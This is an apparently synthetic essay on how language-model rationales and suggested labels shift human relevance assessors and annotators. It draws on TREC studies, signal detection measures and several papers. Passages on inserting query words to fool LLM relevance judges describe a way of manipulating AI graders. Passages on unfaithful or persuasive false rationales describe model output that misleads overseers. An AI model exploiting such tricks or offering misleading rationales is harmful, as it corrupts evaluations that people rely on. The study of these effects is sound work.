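# How language-model rationales change human assessors' judgments, and why false rationales go unnoticed

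## Rationales, assessors and how their effect is measured

A rationale is a text that gives reasons for a judgment. Language models now write rationales for people whose job is to judge documents, claims or answers one at a time, and these people often read the model's reasons before recording their own judgment. For example, an assessor might see the search query "ibuprofen with lisinopril" above a passage from a health website about how anti-inflammatory painkillers can weaken the effect of ACE inhibitors on blood pressure. The passage mentions neither drug by name. A model's verdict, "highly relevant", appears next to the passage with three sentences of reasons: ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller; lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor; the passage therefore covers the combination in the query. The assessor has to grade the passage from 0 to 3 and go on to the next one.

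The rationale gives an assessor who did not know what lisinopril was the fact they were missing. But its three sentences would have looked just as orderly if lisinopril were actually a different kind of drug.

An assessor is anyone whose judgment somebody else records as a result or a label, such as a relevance judge, an annotator, a fact-checker, a screener of proposals or a grader of model output. Engineers score search systems against relevance judgments, which are graded decisions on how well a document answers a query. Developers train classifiers on annotators' labels and language models on graders' preferences. An assessor's mistakes therefore affect how other systems are trained and scored. If assessors accept a model's verdicts because its prose is convincing, a score based on their judgments partly measures agreement with that model and is not an independent human check.

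### What the assessor may be reading

Sometimes the assessor sees only the model's verdict, called a suggested label, before giving their own. This label can influence people even without reasons. When reasons accompany the label, they may have very different origins.

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened rewriting of that text. A post-hoc explanation is written to justify an answer that is already fixed. Any chatbot will write one on request, even for an answer that another model gave. A two-sided explanation argues both for and against the same answer.

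Products differ in which of these they show. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to give users a summary of the chain of thought, while DeepSeek's R1 model exposes the chain itself. Outsiders cannot compare the apparent summary with the original chain, so they cannot rule out that it is a post-hoc explanation. Researchers who want to study raw chains therefore have to take them from models that expose them, even if their assessors use other models at work. Two-sided explanations appear when someone designs the task to include them. Palod and colleagues liken them to peer review, in which a referee sets out the case for and against a paper and an area chair weighs the two.

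### Three separate faults

People tend to call a rationale "wrong" without saying which part is wrong, so we distinguish three faults and illustrate each with an invented example based on the drug query.

The conclusion may be false even when every sentence of the rationale is true. Suppose the passage explained how lisinopril lowers blood pressure but didn't mention painkillers, and the model still graded it "highly relevant" because it explains lisinopril clearly. That grade would be wrong because the searcher wanted to know about a combination of drugs.

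A rationale can also support a correct conclusion with a false reason. For example, it could give the correct verdict on the original passage but describe lisinopril as a beta blocker and the passage as a warning about beta blockers. An assessor who accepts this rationale records the right grade but picks up a false belief about a medicine. An assessor who spots the error may also reject the correct verdict.

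The reasons can also be true and support the verdict without having played any part in producing it. Suppose the model graded the passage highly because the page's title repeated the words of the query, would have done so whatever text was underneath, and only afterwards came up with the reasons about pharmacology. Even careful reading wouldn't reveal this, so somebody would have to change the title and see whether the verdict changes too.

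This last fault is a lack of faithfulness. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer, whether or not it is true. How much faithfulness matters to an assessor is disputed. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call it "largely irrelevant" to decisions about single items, since the reader needs to know whether the answer is correct, not how the model reached it. They grant that it may matter for debugging a model or predicting how it will do on new cases. An assessor who sees twenty good rationales and accepts the twenty-first without checking is making such a prediction, so faithfulness may matter to decisions about single items too.

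A hallucinated rationale states something false or unsupported by the material, whether or not its conclusion is right. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from contradiction, where reasoning steps conflict with each other or with the conclusion, and from omission, where a necessary premise or step is missing. Removing the sentence that identifies lisinopril as an ACE inhibitor, for example, would create an omission. The remaining sentences would all be true, and a reader would notice the gap only by trying to reconstruct the argument.

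### Acceptance, accuracy and discrimination

To measure a rationale's effect, an experimenter needs a set of model answers and must know which are right. The acceptance of right outputs, H (for "hits"), is the share of right answers that assessors accept. The acceptance of wrong outputs, F (for "false alarms"), is the share of wrong answers that they accept. F is the usual measure of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct, counting both acceptances of right answers and rejections of wrong ones.

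These numbers mean little without a comparison group, because people accept some wrong answers whatever text they read. If the comparison group sees the model's answer without the rationale, any difference between the groups is due to the rationale. If it sees no model output, the difference also includes the effect of seeing the suggested answer.

The following figures are invented. A model gives 100 answers, 50 of them right. Assessors judge the answers with no rationale, with rationale A, or with rationale B.

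| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | H | F | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 30 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Rationale A | 38 | 35 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 53% | 0.18 | −0.62 |
| Rationale B | 38 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.96 | −0.23 |

A and B each lead assessors to accept eight more right answers, so they would look equally good in a study of right answers alone. But assessors also accept eight more wrong answers with A, and seven fewer with B.

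The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in 1966. The theory supposes that every answer makes some impression of plausibility on the assessor, that right answers on average make a stronger one, and that the assessor accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If one plots the impressions from right answers and those from wrong answers, the result is two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the same measure to people who work with an automated classifier; a d' of zero means that someone cannot tell the two kinds of case apart at all. The threshold has its own measure, the criterion c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, here with F for the false-alarm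 rate:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(F))$$

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, below which that proportion of the area lies. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The same change in percentage points is a larger change in z near 0% or 100%. Raising acceptance from 50% to 60% takes a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations, while raising it from 89% to 99% takes about 1.1.

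Without a rationale, d' is 0.253 − 0.100, or about 0.15. With A it is 0.706 − 0.524, about 0.18, and with B it is 0.706 − (−0.253), about 0.96. A barely changes d' but lowers c from −0.18 to −0.62. A more negative c here means a greater readiness to accept, but this convention varies between authors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models as overseers, a "hit" is the rejection of a flawed recommendation. Swapping the roles leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

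The same work argues against relying on accuracy alone, because a judge's accuracy can change when the judge sees the difference better or just becomes more suspicious. Language-model rationales often make judges more trusting instead, which can look like success. Suppose that 90 of the 100 invented answers had been right, with H and F unchanged. Accuracy would be about 59% without a rationale and about 71% with A, and the twelve-point gain would come entirely from saying yes more often to a model that is usually right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how loosely reliance on a model is related to the accuracy of the final decisions. If a model is right on 7 out of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person follows it on 7 out of 10, the final accuracy can be as low as 40% or as high as 100%, depending on which three recommendations the person overrides.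 If the person cannot tell good recommendations from bad, it averages 58%. The paper also shows that such a person's expected accuracy is never higher than that of the model alone, which is a problem for evaluation, where the human label is supposed to add something.

The formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. It also needs yes-or-no judgments, so grades from 0 to 3 must first be converted to yes or no. It requires a known right answer, but in relevance work the "right" answer may just be what an earlier assessor decided. Estimates of d' are also noisy. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers and independent judgments, the standard error of d' in the invented example is about 0.25. The difference between 0.15 and 0.18 is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, and even B's advantage is only a little over twice its own standard error.

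### Something to check, or a sign of competence

One of the two main expectations about rationales is that they give the reader something to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that designers of explanations have mostly assumed that people will analyse each explanation and use its content to identify suggestions based on faulty reasoning. Fok and Weld take the stricter view that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their model case is a maze with the proposed route drawn in, because finding a route takes a long search but following one takes seconds. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, by their classification, the explanation made verification possible, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but a bare recommendation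 with a confidence score had the same effect. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already published, which is a much easier test than predicting new ones. Verifiability also depends on the reader. A pharmacist can check "lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor" from memory, while a reader without that knowledge needs a drug reference.

Buçinca and colleagues do not believe that readers do this checking. They think people avoid the effort of evaluating every explanation and instead form a general idea of how good the AI is, taking an explanation as a "general signal of competence" whatever its content. This predicts the pattern of rationale A in the invented figures, where H and F rise together and d' stays the same, whereas the first expectation predicts rationale B. To test whether effort was the obstacle, they had 199 people pick lower-carbohydrate replacements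 for ingredients in pictures of meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the explanation, but did not eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Before language models became the usual source of rationales, the evidence mostly favoured the signal. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The experimenters chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blind agreement would bring no advantage. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation (highlighted words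 or sentences for the reviews, short written arguments for the logic questions). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, accuracy was about five points higher when the AI was wrong and its choice was explained. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors there were on reviews people could easily judge for themselves, and that participants learned to discount the AI. Participants had feedback after every item, which few working assessors get.

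Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that whether explanations reduce over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes. In five studies, 731 participants had to find the true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall. Highlighting the path on the maze made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, and so did a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent. When the highlighting changed colour at the wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Writing the same paths out in words ("left, up, right") left people as over-reliant as they were with no explanation,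 because they had to trace each word on the maze. A language model's rationale is also text that an assessor has to check against the item, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that for a reading-comprehension question, checking a written explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. On their account, a rationale for a short passage should do little to reduce over-reliance, unless it supplies a fact that the assessor lacks and can easily confirm.

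## Relevance judgments where assessors missed a connection

In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) believe that assessors misjudged many short passages because they missed a connection to the query. The passages come from a standard test collection for search systems, from the 2019 Deep Learning track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Each item pairs a query typed into Microsoft's Bing with a passage from a web page, and a NIST assessor graded the pair from 0 to 3. NIST kept 43 of 200 candidate queries, according to *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020), and Benescu and de Jong used 9,260 graded pairs.

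Benescu and de Jong wanted to show a weakness in search by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It can miss a good answer that doesn't resemble the question, a weakness they call short-sightedness. They expected language models that read and grade each pair of query and passage to do better, but when they scored both kinds of system against NIST's grades, the best language models only matched the embeddings. They then asked whether NIST's grades had the same weakness.

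Benescu and de Jong had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grade the pairs with and without reasoning before the answer. The assessors' mean grade was 0.79, while GPT-5.1's was 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. Reasoning also doubled the number of pairs that the model graded 3 and the assessor graded 0, to 94. Benescu and de Jong attribute 89 of these to mistakes by the assessors and 5 to mistakes by the model.

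### What the assessor had to know

On TREC's scale, a 3 means that the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A 2 means that it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material. A 1 means that it seems related but doesn't answer the query, and a 0 that it has nothing to do with it. Benescu and de Jong print eleven of the 89 supposed human mistakes and all five of the model's. The assessor gave a 0 to every pair in this selection:

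| Query | Content of the passage | GPT-5.1 without reasoning | GPT-5.1 with reasoning | Whose mistake, by their count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axon terminals or synaptic knob definition | Small bulges at the end of the axon send messages to other neurons | 2 | 3 | Assessor's |
| do goldfish grow | "Average ones" are four to six inches long but can reach seven | 2 | 3 | Assessor's |
| difference between rn and bsn | Graduates have a BSN but must pass state boards to become an RN | 3 | 3 | Assessor's |
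| how long is life cycle of flea | Adults live 7 to 10 days and lay eggs on moist soil or in cracks | 2 | 3 | Assessor's |
| example of monotonic function | A percentage grew "monotonically" from one election to the next | 2 | 3 | Assessor's |
| lps laws definition | Lipopolysaccharides (LPS) are large molecules | 1 | 3 | Model's |
| is cdg airport in main paris | A list of meanings of "CDG", including the code of an airport "in Paris, France" | 2 | 3 | Model's |

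The axon passage breaks off at the words "are called", just before naming the bulges. A reader needs to know that these bulges are the axon terminals to recognize the passage as a definition, although the query offers a hint, since a terminal is an end and a knob is a bulge. As in the favourable case at the end of the previous section, a rationale could supply the missing fact in one sentence, and the assessor could easily confirm it in any biology glossary. A passage on exons has the same gap. It correctly defines them as portions of DNA that code for part of the mature messenger RNA, but never uses the word "exon".

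Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the examples. The goldfish passage requires no knowledge of biology; the reader only has to accept that the "average ones" are goldfish. The nursing passage names both qualifications and explains how they differ, so the assessor's 0 looks like an ordinary slip. Even the axon grade may have another cause. A second passage for the same query also has a 0, and it describes where the terminals lie and what they connect to, also without naming them. An assessor who didn't know the anatomy would have given both passages a 0, but so would one who thought a passage must name what it defines.

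The flea passage may not be about fleas. Ohio State University Extension says adult fungus gnats live "about 7 to 10 days", the same words as in the passage, and Colorado State University Extension says they lay eggs in the cracks of the growing medium. Fleas live on warm-blooded animals and in their nests, and a table titled *General Life Cycle of Some Medically Important Arthropods* lists an adult flea's lifespan as 365 days. Benescu and de Jong print only part of the passage, and the rest could conceivably mention fleas. But if the passage describes gnats, as seems likely, the assessor was right to give it a 0, and both GPT-5.1 and the two researchers accepted a connection that didn't exist.

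The monotonic pair is doubtful for a different reason. A monotonic function never changes direction, so a percentage that rises at every election is, strictly speaking, an example. But a person who types "example of monotonic function" probably wants something from a mathematics lesson. More importantly, the model's 3 doesn't fit TREC's definition, which requires the passage to be dedicated to the query, and this passage is about elections. The assessor's 0 may still be too low, since one could reasonably defend a 1 or perhaps a 2.

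The model's error on "lps laws definition" is clearer. The searcher probably meant the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act, California's law on involuntary psychiatric treatment. For two passages, GPT-5.1 matched the initials to a molecule in the outer membrane of bacteria. It had given both passages a 1 without reasoning, so reasoning turned a mild error into the largest one the scale allows. On the eleven printed human mistakes, by contrast, the model had already given a 2 or a 3 without reasoning. TREC counts both grades as relevant in yes-or-no judgments, so reasoning raised some of these grades but didn't change whether any passage counted as relevant.

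### Who checked the 94 pairs

Benescu and de Jong arrived at the figure of 89 mistakes by reading the pairs themselves. They describe no outside judges, subject experts or procedure for settling doubtful cases. Of the five errors they concede, they write that "we believe" the passages do not fully answer the query. They don't describe any blinding either, though hiding the grades would have achieved little, because anyone who knew how they selected the pairs knew that the model had given each one a 3 and the assessor a 0. They also had a hypothesis that predicted which side would be wrong.

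They may also have applied their standard inconsistently. One of the five conceded errors concerns a passage on American entry into the First World War. The passage mentions Germany's submarine campaign and the Zimmermann telegram, but they hold that it doesn't fully answer why the United States joined. By that standard, the election percentages don't deserve a 3 as an example of a monotonic function.

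The 94 pairs also account for little of the gap between GPT-5.1 and the assessors. Over 9,260 pairs, the difference of 0.44 between the two means comes to about 4,070 grade points. The 94 pairs contribute three points each, for a total of 282, or about 7%. Much of the rest comes from pairs that the assessor graded 0 and the model graded 1, which Benescu and de Jong did not re-judge. A model that gave higher grades overall, with a lower criterion but the same d', would produce the same pattern, including more jumps from 0 to 3. Ruling this out would require re-judging a random sample that also included pairs on which the model gave the lower grade.

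*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) provides something close to an independent check of the human grades. Eight academics who work on search re-graded part of the same collection. They knew that NIST had graded the passages but did not see the grades, and they could look up unfamiliar topics in a search engine. Of 800 passages that NIST had graded 0, 13% received a different grade, mostly a 1. Nine went from 0 to 3. If about half of the 9,260 pairs have a 0 from NIST, as in the paper's pilot sample, the same rate would produce about 50 jumps from 0 to 3 in the whole collection, compared with the 94 that GPT-5.1 produced. The estimate of 50 is based on only nine cases and could easily be off by a factor of two, but it makes it plausible that a good share of the 94 zeros are open to challenge.

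Parry and colleagues also looked at why these grades had changed. They found that some of the nine passages referred to their subject only as "it" or "they", and give the goldfish query as an example. Some of the new assessors said they thought such a passage was relevant but couldn't grade it that way because it wasn't self-contained. These assessors had seen the connection and decided it didn't count, so a rationale pointing it out would have given them no new information.

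The topics on which people disagreed provide better evidence of missing knowledge. Parry and colleagues report lower agreement on legal and medical queries, and their assessors from outside the United States found American topics hard. That could matter for a query like "difference between a mcdouble and a double cheeseburger", which is among the eleven. The passage for that query begins with one slice of cheese instead of two, and the reader has to know which burger has one slice. Still, the new assessors did not generally think that NIST had been too strict. When they disagreed with its grades, they often chose lower ones, changing a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. This is partly a result of the study design, since they re-graded all the passages NIST had graded above 0 but only a sample of the zeros.

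### Connections that are only shared words

Language models have often labelled non-relevant passages as relevant. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 4,222 passages from later TREC collections. NIST's assessors had judged 33% of these relevant. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 labelled 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. GPT-4's labels matched the assessors' for 92% of the passages it labelled non-relevant, but for only 56% of those it labelled relevant. The passages that models wrongly labelled relevant contained more of the query's words than those they correctly labelled non-relevant.

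To test whether the words themselves were responsible, Alaofi and colleagues drew 100 random words from a corpus of American English and inserted the query somewhere among them. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these texts perfectly relevant, while the newer GPT-4o rarely did. GPT-4 also made this mistake less often when the prompt asked it to explain its judgment first, and on the real passages that prompt lowered the share it called relevant from 53% to 31%. For GPT-4o the same change raised the share slightly, from 32% to 38%, and in Benescu and de Jong's experiment reasoning raised GPT-5.1's grades. Evidently, making a model give reasons or reason at length doesn't reliably make it stricter.

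Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, repeated the insertion test with four small open models on the 2019 and 2020 TREC collections. They put one sentence at the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had graded 0. When that sentence was just the query, Google's Gemma graded most of the passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. Another version answered the query without using any of its words. For "do goldfish grow" it began "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size", which helps only a reader who knows that a goldfish is a cyprinid, a member of the carp family. Most of the models gave these passages a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3.

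Yu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise relevance when the familiar words are absent. Benescu and de Jong find the same fault in human assessors. But a correct answer followed by a paragraph of unrelated text very nearly fits TREC's definition of a grade of 2, so some of the models' grades were right. All four models were also far smaller than GPT-5.1.

Shared words explain GPT-5.1's error on "lps laws definition", and probably the one on the list of meanings of "CDG", but they are a poor explanation for most of the supposed human mistakes. Benescu and de Jong report an average embedding similarity between query and passage of 0.44 for the 94 pairs, compared with 0.50 for the model's true positives and 0.62 for the five errors they concede. They take the low figure as a sign that the model identified relevant passages that bore little resemblance to the query, but a passage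 on the wrong subject would also have low similarity. The flea passage scores 0.38 and the monotonic one 0.14.

### Whose knowledge counts

If the person who typed "axon terminals or synaptic knob definition" would have been as puzzled by the passage about bulges as the assessor was, the passage may not be relevant. Benescu and de Jong count a passage as relevant if it contains the answer, so they consider an assessor who misses it mistaken. One could object that a search engine exists to help the person searching, and that an answer they can't recognise doesn't help them.

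TREC's definitions do not settle this, because they require the passage to contain the answer but do not specify who must be able to see it. Alaofi and colleagues describe one of their prompts as similar to the instructions for TREC's judges. In it, they ask the reader to imagine writing a report on the topic and to consider whether any of the information would go into it. Someone writing a report has time to look up a term, so this favours Benescu and de Jong's view. On either view, a 0 seems too low for the axon passage, since a sentence about the end of the axon is clearly related to axon terminals. But a 3 is also hard to defend, because the passage stops before naming what it defines. Benescu and de Jong blamed either the assessor or the model for each disagreement, and had no category for pairs on which both were wrong.

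The prompt for GPT-5.1 further weakens Benescu and de Jong's reading. It told the model to judge the passage against the query only, "ignoring any external knowledge you might have". Taken literally, that rules out connecting bulges to axon terminals wherever the connection depends on knowledge of anatomy. In some of the cases that Benescu and de Jong count as successes for GPT-5.1, the model's judgments were less consistent with this instruction than those of the assessors in Parry and colleagues' study who insisted on self-contained passages.

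Assessors disagreed about relevance long before language models were involved. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge. Gold judges were experts in the task who had created the search topics, silver judges were experts who had not created them, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic creators. Agreement between the three groups was low. The 2019 queries came from a search engine's logs, so the people who wrote them, who knew what they wanted and how much they already understood, took no part in the grading.

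Parry and colleagues show how much an assessor has to invent about the searcher. They asked their assessors to write down what they thought the searcher needed. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. Another imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and by that standard almost every passage was non-relevant. Agreement on this query was close to chance. The assessors disagreed because they had different searchers in mind, not because either was mistaken about the medicine, so a rationale that explained dysarthria would not have brought their grades together.

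The searcher's own query is a clue that is easy to overlook. Someone who typed "do goldfish grow" and got back a passage about "average ones" that reach seven inches will naturally assume that the ones are goldfish. Parry and colleagues mention this inference as one way such passages can satisfy a query. It supports the generous grade only if the passage really is about goldfish. With the flea query, the same assumption would probably leave the searcher believing that fleas live for ten days.

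A rationale affects this dispute because the assessor reads it and the searcher usually doesn't. Once a model has explained that the bulges are axon terminals, the assessor sees an answer in the passage and may well give it a 3. If the search product shows the passage without the explanation, that grade overstates how useful the passage is to someone who doesn't know the anatomy. Developers who give assessors rationales therefore need to decide whether they are measuring what a passage contains or what a searcher could get from it unaided.

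### The chains of thought that nobody read

In Benescu and de Jong's experiments, no assessor saw any reasoning, and they prompted the models for only a single number. One model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, failed to comply on 7,473 of the 9,260 pairs. In the example they print, its response was that a passage on humans and their environment discussed the relationship but never defined "environment". That was a usable rationale, but they needed numbers and had to drop the model from the comparison. Their results therefore can't show whether an assessor who read GPT-5.1's reasoning about the axon passage would have changed the 0.

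They propose such a test as future work. Trained annotators would compare the existing human grades with the model's and decide which were right, using the model's chain of thought as an argument for its grade. The proposal is reasonable, but it would mix up two effects. An annotator may side with the model because the chain pointed to a real connection or because the chain was persuasive, and only someone who already knows the right answer can tell which happened. An annotator who knew nothing about gnats would have little reason to question a chain that treated the insect in the flea passage as a flea. To separate the effects, experts would first have to decide the correct grades without seeing the model's. Other annotators would then grade the same pairs with or without the chain. Many of the pairs would need to be like "lps laws definition", where the connection is false.

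## Relevance and annotation work that starts from a model's suggestion

In the test that Benescu and de Jong propose, annotators might side with the model because of its label alone. We therefore need to know how a label without reasons affects annotators before we can tell what the reasons add. NIST's assessors provided some evidence in 2024, when they did part of their work with a model's labels and part without.

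The assessors worked on TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection for passages and has a language model write an answer that cites them. The assessors graded how relevant passages were to each query and checked whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did both tasks, prompted to give a label without an explanation.

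### Relevance grades

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which assessors graded passages. The track received 77 runs from 19 teams, where a run is one system's ranked results for all the queries. For 27 queries, assessors graded passages from 0 to 3 in the usual way. For another 29, they didn't see the passages that GPT-4o had graded 0, or its grades for the rest. For a further 30, they again didn't see the passages graded 0, but they received the rest in groups labelled with GPT-4o's grades, which they could change.

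Each set of grades produces a ranking of the runs. Upadhyay and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when unrelated. The figures below use a common score that is higher when a system puts highly graded passages near the top of its first twenty results.

| What the assessors saw | Queries | Tau with GPT-4o's ranking, averaged over single queries | Tau with GPT-4o's ranking, all queries combined |
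|---|---|---|---|
| All passages, no grades | 27 | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4o's zeros removed, no grades | 29 | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4o's zeros removed, grades shown | 30 | 0.718 | 0.867 |

The effect of the suggested label is the difference between the last two rows. On single queries, assessors who knew the model's grades produced rankings closer to the model's. The gap of 0.10 is uncertain because the two rows cover different queries, and the figures changed by up to about 0.09 in either direction when Upadhyay and colleagues recomputed them on random samples of two-thirds of the queries. The gap was also smaller on the two other scores they used, and it disappeared when all queries were combined.

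They then took the fully manual grades as the standard. System rankings from the assisted grades were no closer to the manual ranking than rankings from GPT-4o's grades alone, so they concluded that having people edit the model's grades brought no obvious benefit for its cost. This result concerns rankings of whole systems, in which many errors on single passages cancel out. It also can't show whether assistance made the grades better than manual ones, because any departure from the manual ranking counts as a loss. No two assessors graded the same query independently, so how closely two manual rankings would have matched is unknown.

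The assessors did not accept all of the model's grades. Among other changes, they lowered 182 passages from 3 to 2 and raised 75 from 1 to 3. One disagreement resembles the axon passage in the previous section. For the query "what change did marius make in the roman empire", a passage described Marius accurately through a series of clues but did not name him. GPT-4o gave it a 3, and the assessor, working in one of the two assisted conditions, gave it a 0. Even if the assessor saw the 3, it would not have shown what the model had recognised, whereas a one-sentence rationale could have named Marius. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, GPT-4o gave a 3 to a passage on batteries and light bulbs, and again the assessor gave a 0. A rationale there could only have argued for a broad reading of "electronic devices", because there was no missing fact to supply.

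### Support labels

In the track's other task, assessors read an answer sentence and the first passage it cited, and judged whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' labels with GPT-4o's. On 22 topics, with 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, assessors worked from scratch, and their labels matched the model's 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, with 4,165 pairs, assessors started from GPT-4o's label and could edit it, and the labels matched 72.1% of the time.

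The rise was uneven. The following rates come from the percentages that Thakur and colleagues give for each combination of labels:

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor chose the same label, working from scratch | Assessor chose the same label, editing GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

Agreement rose most on "partial support", the label most open to interpretation. But when GPT-4o chose "full support", the assessor chose "no support" about 13% of the time in both conditions. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that assessors went along with the model unless it had made a real mistake.

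Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge, from scratch, 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the first assessor disagreed. On the pairs from the first condition, this independent judge chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the assessor's 31%. On the pairs from the editing condition, the figures were 52% and 37%. The judge therefore agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors, even when the assessors had seen its label and overruled it. In the examples the researchers examined, assessors had missed supporting sentences in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o also made errors, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing and sometimes giving "partial support" to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

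This is evidence in favour of the model's labels, but it comes from a single judge, who chose "full support" for half of the pairs and may just have been more lenient than NIST's assessors. Like the 94 disputed pairs from the 2019 collection, the sample contains only disagreements. If an assessor adopted a wrong label from GPT-4o, that pair counts as an agreement, so nobody re-judged it.

### Why a rise in agreement is ambiguous

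Suppose an assessor adopts the suggestion outright with probability *a*, and otherwise judges independently and agrees with the model at rate *p*. The measured agreement is then

$$A = a + (1-a)\,p$$

With *p* = 0.55 and *a* = 0.4, this comes to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.73. Agreement rises by 18 points although nobody looks at any item more carefully. In the support task, *p* was 0.56 and *A* was 0.721, so *a* ≈ 0.37. Assessors who copied GPT-4o's label on a little over a third of the pairs and judged the rest as before would have produced the whole increase.

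Assessors probably didn't copy the model's labels at random, though. They chose "no support" for about 13% of the model's "full support" labels in both conditions, and random copying would have reduced that to about 8%. They seem to have adopted the model's label mostly on close calls. They may have deferred to the model when they were unsure, or its labels may have given them a more consistent idea of what "partial" covers. The two conditions also used different topics, which may explain some of the pattern.

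Deferring to a model doesn't necessarily make labels less accurate. If the model is right at rate *m* and the unaided assessor at rate *h*, an assessor who copies the model on a random fraction *a* of items has an accuracy of *am* + (1 − *a*)*h*, which is higher than *h* when the model is more accurate than the assessor. Even then, the labels are no longer a fully independent check on the model.

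Separating correction from deference requires data that the TREC tasks did not collect. Like a test of rationales, it needs correct labels from independent experts and some wrong suggestions. It also needs the assessor's own judgment from before seeing the suggestion. In an invented example, two assessors each judge 200 yes-or-no items and at first agree with the model on 110. Of the 90 disagreements, the model is right on 45 and the assessor on 45. The first assessor switches to the model's answer on 27 of the items where the model is right and 9 where it is wrong. The other switches on 18 of each kind. Both end up agreeing with the model on 146 items, or 73%, but switching gives the first a net gain of 18 correct labels and the second no net gain.

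### Suggestions for subjective labels

Many annotation tasks have no expert answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied one such task with 410 crowdworkers. It used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about vaccination and community resources during the pandemic, and 200 from conversations in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election. For each quote, annotators marked every theme that applied from a list of 20 for New York or 41 for Boston. Five people annotated each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

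A control group for each city saw no suggestions. On the New York quotes, Schroeder and colleagues tried three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions to other groups: a plain list of "suggested tags", the same list with AI named as the source, and a form with the suggested themes already highlighted. On the Boston quotes they tried only the plain list. The New York results were as follows:

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
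|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |
| Quotes with the theme "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 (plain list) |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. All five annotators agreed most often when the themes were already highlighted. Naming AI as the source did not notably change how helpful people found the suggestions.

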